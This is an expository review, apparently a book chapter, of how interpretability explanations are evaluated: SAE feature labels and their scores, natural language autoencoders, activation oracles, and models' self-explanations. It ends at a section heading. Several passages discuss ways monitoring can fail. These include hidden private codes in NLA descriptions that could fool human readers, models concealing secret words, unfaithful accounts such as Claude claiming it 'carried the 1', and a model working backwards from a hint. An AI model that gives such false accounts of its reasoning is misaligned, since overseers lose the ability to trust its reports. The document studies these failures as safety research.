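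The experiments covered common concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, which account for 27% of all the labels. The tasks included converting units and naming capitals. The researchers swapped growing groups of neurons, chosen at random, by the scores of their labels, or by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones. Numbers were an exception, but even there the neurons chosen by activity did far better than those chosen by label.

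The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so part of the problem is that models spread concepts over many neurons. The labels were also a poor way to choose neurons, because choosing them by their activity worked much better. An engineer who wanted to edit how the model handles verbs or capitals would have gained almost nothing from the labels.

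### Scores that overlook a wrong label

A useful score should fall when a label gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 kinds of score in image and language models. They started with a correct label and a list of the inputs that fit it. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the list, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs, which makes the label too broad. They then counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

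Their simplest example is a neuron that responds to pets. Among six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active only on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The label "dog" has perfect precision, because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. The correct label, "pet", is perfect on both measures, so either measure alone would score a wrong label as highly as the right one.

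These are some of the results for real neurons, rounded to whole percentages:

| Score | Fell when the label was too narrow | Fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC (how well a ranking separates two groups) | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99% | 100% |
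| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Several common practices correspond to the weaker rows. Asking people whether the strongest texts fit a label measures only recall. Bills and colleagues calculated their correlations on a mixture of strongest and random texts. Korznikov and colleagues report accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive texts, which is balanced accuracy. All three methods can fail to detect that a label is too broad.

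Scores miss overly broad labels mainly because the concepts are rare. In simulations with neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected these labels. For rarer concepts, the wrongly included inputs are a small share of the many inactive ones, as the 30 texts with years were in the example. This matters especially for SAE features, which are rarely active.

Only five scores passed both tests: correlation on an ordinary sample, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes can still be misleading in other ways. All five scores concern only the inputs that activate a unit.

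Scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the feature. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the labels, and the wording of the labels. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For detection, reliability was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in another when only the wording of the labels changed. With a new random draw of example texts, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, at 0.24 and 0.27.

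This instability was not visible in the average scores, which stayed fairly steady while the scores of individual features rose and fell. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features from one random draw of example texts overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. A feature chosen for its top-scoring label may therefore have ranked first only because of the texts drawn. Repeating the test with new example texts is a simple way to check.

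### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

A label can be right about the inputs and still describe nothing that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights, which can't do anything useful with language. As a control, they replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. They then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

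In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the small models. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable, but Heap and colleagues got similar results with detection. They also compared averages, which are steadier than the scores of single features.

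One likely explanation is that a network with random weights still gives the same word the same starting vector every time, and its layers transform this vector without erasing it. An SAE can then find a feature for that word, but the control had no such regularity to find. For instance, in an untrained Pythia model, one feature was active on the word "papers", and its label correctly described this.

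Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for abstract concepts would. In the random versions, most features responded to only one token or a few. Some of the trained model's features responded to many different tokens and also had high-scoring labels, so the researchers don't rule out that SAEs learn something from training, but they conclude that the average score can't show whether SAEs do.

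Korznikov and colleagues made part of the SAE random instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, but kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point. The labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning, so the similar scores are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. In a stricter version, they randomly set the part of the SAE that determines which texts activate a feature and kept it fixed during training. About 30% of those features still scored above 0.7.

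A random baseline is therefore an informative control that takes little effort to run. A score of 0.90 is impressive if a random SAE or random model gets 0.55, but not if it gets 0.88.

### A scorer that never reads the label

The test texts may contain clues to the right answers that have nothing to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for neurons and features. In the data for GPT-2 small, texts on which a feature was active had 1.9 marked tokens on average, while inactive texts had 3.6. A rule that only counted marked tokens, and was given the number in the inactive texts, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. A similar rule that was not given this number was also more accurate than the language models on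 500 new features (0.902 versus 0.844).

The original OpenAI data have a related weakness. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activity. A rule that predicted activity on every token of the five strongest texts, and none elsewhere, reached 0.23. GPT-4 wasn't given the information about which texts these were, so it couldn't use this rule. But the comparison shows that a method can score higher than GPT-4 did without identifying which tokens within a text activate the neuron.

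Chen found little sign that the language models had exploited the number of marks. The result for one of the two scoring models hardly changed when active and inactive texts carried equal numbers of marks. Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about a label if a rule that ignores the label can reach the same level, but doesn't claim that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong.

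A good control is to shuffle the labels, so that each feature gets another feature's label, and score them again. Chen did this on newly cut texts without the misleading clues. With the commercial model Jev as the scorer, the average correlation was 0.331 for the real labels and 0.013 for the shuffled ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. The real labels clearly helped both models predict activity, though the correlations are much lower than the 0.8 that Bills and colleagues took as a sign of a good label.

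### Labels based on effects

None of these controls tests what will happen if an engineer switches a feature on. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to label a feature by its effects on the model's output. The first takes the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for all tokens, and applies it directly to the feature's direction. It then lists the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. The second raises the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model writes a label from the list.

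One feature, for example, was active mainly on texts about business and competition but promoted words related to war. Together, these observations suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation would have suggested alone.

The researchers tested the labels against both inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated texts while forcing the feature to high values, and did the same with two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so a random guess would be correct one time in three.

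Labels based on active texts usually did better on the input test, and those based on effects usually did better on the output test. The gap varied with the model and the kind of feature, and the largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combinations of both kinds generally did best on both tests, and on Gemma 2 they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. Even so, success on the output test reached only about 66% for features of the activations passed between layers, and 45–50% for features of the feed-forward blocks.

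Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests:

- In 41% of cases, the labels were similar.
- In 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together.
- In another 23%, the label based on effects was a broader version of the other.
- In 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

Labels based on effects can also help researchers correct mistakes about features that seem never to be active. The researchers took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" because none of its texts had activated them. Using prompts built from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses, they activated 62% of the features from the activations between layers and 9% of those from the feed-forward blocks.

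These methods can describe only effects that the model's vocabulary can express, so they work poorly for features such as those that track a token's position in the text. The researchers call the output test fairly noisy. Their input test is lenient. A label of "numbers" for a feature that responds only to years would probably pass, because some of the sentences with numbers would contain years and the other sentences would not.

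### Near misses and second labels

The test texts must include near misses to catch a label that is too broad or too narrow. For the neuron labelled "years", these might be house numbers and four-digit prices, which resemble years, and references such as "the year before last", which contain no digits. Random texts contain few of these. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated their extra-labels test with broader categories in place of random additions and got almost the same results, so the weakness also applies to mistakes that a labelling model could plausibly make.

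Counterexamples can improve labels as well as test them. OpenAI reports that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels using each neuron's activity on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses features' activity to train the labelling model itself, because existing methods often produce labels that are invented or too general.

Near misses written by a language model can't replace natural texts. A model asked for sentences about years will produce typical ones and leave out many that fit. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based only on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow. Huang and colleagues' two-sided design avoids this by also searching natural texts for activity the label doesn't cover.

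A tester should also check what a new labelling method was compared with. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels from a feature's direction without using example texts. Its main measure is agreement with a filtered set of existing labels, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish whether the labels are correct. If the existing labels share an error, a method scores higher for reproducing it. In *DECODE*, experts label a small sample, and the system extends their labels to the remaining features. The evidence for it is a case study in which three experts examined an SAE with 16,384 features.

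Sometimes a unit responds to several things, so one label can't fully describe it. Feldhus and Kopf describe PRISM, a method that can give one unit several labels, and mention evidence that a neuron may represent different concepts at different levels of activity. The neuron in the example could respond strongly to years and weakly to something else.

Suppose the other 20 active texts all contain prices and no other text does. The label "years or prices" then fits 70 texts, and the neuron is active on 40 of them. Recall rises from 0.5 to 1, precision from 0.4 to 0.57, and F1 from 0.44 to 0.73. The remaining errors are the 30 texts that mention a year without activating the neuron. Adding labels can't remove these errors, but narrowing "years" to "years of birth" might. Adding labels also never reduces recall, so a tester who measures only recall has no reason to stop adding them.

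## Checking sentences translated from a model's activations

A sentence that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes about an activation is harder to check than a label for a neuron or feature. A label such as "years" is supposed to hold on every input, so researchers can test it on new texts. The NLA's sentence describes only the activation at one token of one text, at one layer. The usual check is whether another model can rebuild the activation from the sentence, but a sentence can pass and still be wrong about what the activation does.

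### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace that token's vector with the activation. The verbaliser then writes a description in a few short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input and produces a vector that estimates the original activation.

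If h is the original activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, training minimises the average squared distance between the guess and the original:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The average runs over activations from a large collection of texts and over the descriptions the verbaliser might write for each. The researchers convert this loss into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

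FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignores the description and always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from always outputting h̄.

An unmodified copy of the language model writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never encountered a middle-layer activation in the place of a word. The researchers therefore started with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and summarised what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. At this point, the verbaliser has only learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's guesses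 about what the studied model might be processing.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely approximate the original activation. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions at the same time. By the end of training, the FVE is 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. They stay in English because the verbaliser starts from English summaries and a penalty discourages it from straying too far from how it wrote after the first stage. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Even with both safeguards, the writing got steadily worse during reinforcement learning.

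### Oracles that answer a set question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?". In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, researchers used one to extract a secret word from the activations of a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at the word but never states it.

Researchers train oracles on questions with known answers. For example, they can tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations during the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about the topic. This limits the training data to cases where someone already knows what the activations should contain. Training an NLA doesn't require known answers, because the reconstructor's guess only has to match the original activation.

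An oracle is convenient for someone who knows what to ask, but the question can suggest the answer. If an investigator asks whether a model takes the user for a child, the oracle's answer may be only a guess. It would be better evidence if an NLA mentioned a child unprompted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle to explain a model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

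*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar problems with publicly released oracles. Their answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and they confidently made things up when pressed for details. Many of their apparent successes can be explained by their training, which consists mostly of predicting the tokens near an activation. An oracle can therefore work out the nearby text and paraphrase it without finding anything deeper in the activation.

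### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five tasks where they knew what the activations should contain. Performance improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small. For instance, accuracy on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests therefore show that training makes the descriptions more informative, but they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond what is in the text.

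The researchers also looked for hidden codes, meaning information in the order of the passages or in odd word choices that the reconstructor could use but a human reader would miss. If the descriptions contained such a code, rewriting them without changing their meaning should make the reconstruction much worse. The researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. It fell much further when they cut a description to two or three sentences, but a summary also leaves out ordinary information.

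The editing experiments provide stronger evidence, because they test whether a description has anything to do with the model's behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot that earlier research had used to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme in advance. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

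Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added this direction to Claude's activation at the line break, at a chosen strength α:

h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

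The researchers' other experiment avoids the possible objection that adding a direction made from the word "mouse" might encourage Claude to write "mouse" anywhere. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the line of code, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and added the resulting direction at that one token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the thing to produce, so it can't have worked merely by promoting a word.

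This second result is fragile. Opus 4.6's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### How often the descriptions are false

An NLA's description can contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured them by having a language model split descriptions into claims and check each one against the text the studied model had read. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout reinforcement learning.

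Most errors were close to correct. For example, a description for a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and treat individual details with suspicion.

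Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for openly available models. They found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions either contradicted the text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text gave a real name, but it offered three invented ones, including "Kristopher Ellis".

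A language model that saw only these descriptions could still pick a text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. It could also answer questions about properties such as topic, tense and sentiment with 79–86% accuracy. A description can therefore be a useful guide to what a text is about even when most of its specific claims are unsupported.

When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models with the original method, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed flat for Claude. The studies used different models and different judges, so perhaps neither pattern holds generally. But both results count against the hope that better reconstruction will eliminate confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason for that hope, because deleting a true claim from a description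 harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

All these rates are for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody knows the error rate for claims about the model's own processing, such as "This feels like a constructed scenario", which an NLA produced during the blackmail test.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for claims about processing. They consider a description with two claims: that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of the activation space. If so, deleting the second claim would not change the score. Replacing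 it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector, whether or not the claim was true.

Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick out the right person, but the description doesn't establish what the suspect did on the night of the crime.

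*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) shows that descriptions can identify most activations without being accurate. Chalnev independently trained a similar pair of models on Qwen3-8B, an open model. For each of 1,000 activations, the decoder wrote a description and the encoder turned it back into a vector. The original activation nearest to that vector was the correct one in 95.7% of cases.

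But the descriptions were often wrong. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the structure of a female character giving someone a number of objects, but changed the details. On arithmetic such as "4 * 7 =", it mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the answer. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could identify the first digit of the answer perfectly on problems of medium difficulty, so the activations did contain that information. Chalnev concludes that the 95.7% mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

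Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns the objection into a proof. Suppose that a verbaliser swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever they occur, and that the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If σ stands for the swap, AV for the verbaliser and AR for the reconstructor, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The two swaps cancel out, so every reconstruction and every score based on it stay the same. But a person who reads the descriptions will now get every statement about rewards backwards. The same holds for any consistent exchange of one text for another, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

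The proof shows what is possible but doesn't establish what training produces. The paraphrase tests make a large-scale code unlikely in the Claude NLAs, because a reconstructor that relied on private meanings should have failed when somebody else reworded the text. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which training did go wrong. They started one NLA from deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but judges considered only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

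Denamganaï also tested how well a reader can use real descriptions to tell true statements from false ones. A language model wrote a true account of some aspect of a conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as turning a question about trademarks into one about copyright. Another model tried to pick the true account using only the NLA's description. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled descriptions and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% with descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% with those of Gemma-3-12B's. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92–100%. Matching a description to its conversation was much easier, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen.

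These results fit the objection closely, but they concern facts about the conversation rather than the model's processing. Denamganaï therefore added a test of whether the descriptions reveal if a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could infer little about its effect from them.

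### Whose knowledge is in the sentence?

Verbalisers are language models, and their own knowledge can end up in their descriptions. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. It first circulated in 2025, before NLAs existed, and covers two earlier methods: Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of a model without further training, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations.

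On questions such as which currency a country uses, a model that saw only the original text did at least as well on average as either method did with activations. The questions therefore couldn't show whether a verbaliser was reading the activations.

For a better test, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country, a favourite food and other attributes. They trained the studied model, but not the verbaliser, on these facts. When the names and attributes were entirely made up, both methods scored zero. In another version, they gave the people realistic names but shuffled their attributes, so they no longer matched what the names suggested. The verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the studied model had learned, so its answers were apparently based on the names.

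The researchers then reversed the arrangement and trained only the verbaliser on the invented facts. A faithful translation should have scored zero, because the studied model had not been trained on them. LIT still gave the invented answer in 12–45% of cases, depending on the attribute.

These experiments don't show how often an NLA makes the same mistake. Its verbaliser starts as a copy of the studied model, so the two share most of their knowledge. This makes the verbaliser less likely to contradict the model, but it also makes the mistake harder to notice. If a description of a half-finished calculation contains the right answer, the verbaliser may have found the answer in the activation, or it may have recognised the problem and solved it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a verbaliser can do only limited reasoning of this kind because it receives only one activation, but they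 acknowledge that it could describe things that aren't in the activation.

### Do the editing experiments answer the objection?

Replacing "rewarded" with "penalised" changes a claim about what the model is responding to, and Claude's behaviour changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept this result, which seems to answer them directly, but reply that the evidence came from steering the model and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score. A misleading word that led the reconstructor to the same region would have scored just as well.

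They are right about the score. But they also concede in their reply that claims about processing can be tested, and that the reconstructor makes the test fairly easy. They recommend such a test. For example, an investigator could change the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news to say that the model is deciding to state bad news bluntly. If the rebuilt activation hardly changes, the score doesn't support the original claim, and the investigator should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the investigator can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the reply becomes blunter.

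The rhyme experiment does well by this standard. According to the description, Claude was preparing to end the next line with "rabbit", and editing the description before Claude had written any of that line changed the ending. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found planned rhymes by a different method. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA at the layer where that research had located the plan, replacing Haiku's whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text consistently produced "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because its plan matters most at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

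The reward experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the description captured Claude's underlying belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way. The added direction may also work much like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised.

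If so, the edit could have worked even if the original description had been wrong. The comparison with a random direction shows that the content of the edit matters, but not that the verbaliser described this activation correctly. A stricter control would take a description of an activation from an unrelated text about rewards, make the same edit, and add the resulting direction to Claude's activation. If this worked just as well, the experiment would mainly show that the reconstructor can turn words into effective steering directions.

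Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat reconstruction as proof, and they used other methods to check NLA findings about unexpected replies in Russian and a misreported tool result. Šekrst and Geld's practical worry concerns cases where no other check exists, such as whether a model privately believes it is being tested.

### Checking claims one at a time

Since a good overall score can hide false claims, one remedy is to score each claim separately. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this in July 2026 for an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. If r(z) is the score of the original description and r(z′) the score after the change, the claim counts as grounded when

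r(z) − r(z′) > τ

for a small threshold τ. The descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% were grounded.

That figure is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, it detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to encode. A comparison with linear probes is more reliable, and it also suggests that specific facts are hard to find in these activations. The probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the general topic. Much of the detail may be missing from the activation, in which case the verbaliser has to make it up or leave it out.

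A grounded claim can still be false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known, and in all five runs of standard training the NLAs developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. An independent reconstructor that had never seen that verbaliser's descriptions exposed the codes. Where they occurred, the share of claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Denamganaï made a similar comparison with real NLAs and found signs of private conventions in Gemma's but not in Qwen's. These conventions did not account for the difficulty readers had in telling true accounts from false ones.

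Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the studied model instead of the NLA. During training, extra linear predictors push the model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, a separately trained probe could read the chosen content reliably, but new verbalisers stated it correctly only 44–46% of the time, up from almost never.

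The probe was the more useful part. When Dingeto edited descriptions so that they contained lies but still reconstructed well, the probe detected the lies with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP, where 0.5 is chance. But developers have to choose the content in advance and train the model accordingly, so RECAP can't help with a problem that nobody anticipated.

### Rewarding more than the average

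Lek and colleagues changed the reward in September 2026. In the original method, the reconstructor makes a single best guess. They show that a description can rule out many possibilities without improving that guess.

Suppose that an activation can point north, south, east or west with equal probability. The average of the four directions is zero. A description that says "east or west" rules out half of them, but the average of east and west is also zero. For activations and guesses of length 1, the smallest possible expected error is

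2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description. It equals 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser earns nothing for having narrowed the possibilities.

Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" settles the matter. The verbaliser now earns a reward for the information. On three models, this reduced unsupported claims and writing defects compared with NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained by the original method:

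| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, original method | Same, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, original method | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text, but became slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer or refuse a request. Despite the improvement, most claims still lack support. Lek and colleagues also say that the richer reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness to the mechanism. A false statement that helps remove the noise still earns a reward, so Šekrst and Geld's objection also applies to Flow-NLA.

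### More layers, and when to stop training

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) describes several extensions to NLAs, using Qwen3-8B. Their verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of the activations at earlier tokens. The additional layers help when the relevant information is strongest at a layer that a standard NLA doesn't read. For example, for some models trained to keep a secret word, the standard NLA revealed the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on.

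They also added a direct reward for accuracy. For 50 steps after the usual training, they rewarded the verbaliser for true claims and penalised it for false ones, using a language model to judge the descriptions against the text and its likely continuations. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little harm to other abilities. When they had earlier applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. For example, one description had wrongly placed a Korean-language event at particular universities, and its replacement mentioned only a "likely university setting". The rate of false claims can therefore fall because the verbaliser has learned to make vaguer claims.

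The judge can reward only what it can check, so it neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state. The extra training therefore provides no direct evidence about these claims, which are the ones that worry Šekrst and Geld most.

A standard NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. In another extension, Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that can describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Averaging made secret words harder to recover, because they showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. But it helped reveal when Qwen had made up a fact after a tool failed, because signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage.

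Some of their tests provide evidence that descriptions can add to what a model will report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age, an author's native language or a book's period, using 32 wordings of the questions. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions than with the text itself. In the tests that Li and colleagues criticised, by contrast, the text alone was enough. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text, so a more capable model could find the information there.

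Longer training didn't always help. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs over 500 steps, and every ability they measured improved greatly in the first 100. After that, the NLAs kept improving at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. But they got worse at naming a plausible method behind Qwen's answers to maths problems and at revealing the period of a book, even though reconstruction was still improving. Their ability to show whether a misleading hint had caused an answer stayed about the same.

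Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case no amount of training would help. For the abilities that declined, they suspect that details useful to the reconstructor displaced details useful to an investigator. Someone choosing between two versions of an NLA should therefore test both on questions that resemble the one under investigation and have known answers, because the version with the higher FVE may be worse for that investigation.

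## Checking a model's own account of how it works

Training an NLA requires access to a model's weights and a lot of computing power. Asking the model how it reached an answer requires only a chat window, which Barez and colleagues consider the main practical advantage of self-explanations. The model may also have access to information about how it reached an answer it has just given, because attention lets the tokens of its explanation draw on activations from the earlier tokens.

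But a language model has also learned from a huge number of explanations written by people, and it can produce a suitable one for almost any task without using that information. Its account is evidence about the mechanism only if the model would have given a different account had it reached the answer in a different way. Otherwise, the account might still be true, but it gives no reason to believe so.

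### Carrying the one

When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, and carry the 1. The attribution graph from Lindsey and colleagues instead shows the model combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit.

A coarser description of a procedure may leave steps out, but it can't add one that didn't happen. "I added the two numbers" would be true at the level of the problem, whatever procedure Claude used. "I carried the 1" names a step that Claude didn't perform, so Claude's account can't be defended as a description at another level.

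The two procedures would also give different results under intervention. Suppose researchers replaced Claude's internal result for the last digits, 6 + 9, with its result for 2 + 1, and left the rough estimate alone. A model that carries would answer 83, because the last digit is now 3 and there is no 1 to add to 3 + 5. A model that looks for a number near 92 ending in 3 would answer 93. Claude's account is a good justification of the answer and would help a child learn addition, but it appears to be false as a description of Claude's procedure on this prompt.

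Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. If so, it learned the two skills separately, and nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method.

Some of Claude's accounts match what researchers find inside the model. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, they found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. This is weaker evidence of a false account than the addition case, because their method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes. However, when they gave Claude a hint about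 the answer, they found that it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

### Testing the concepts that an explanation cites

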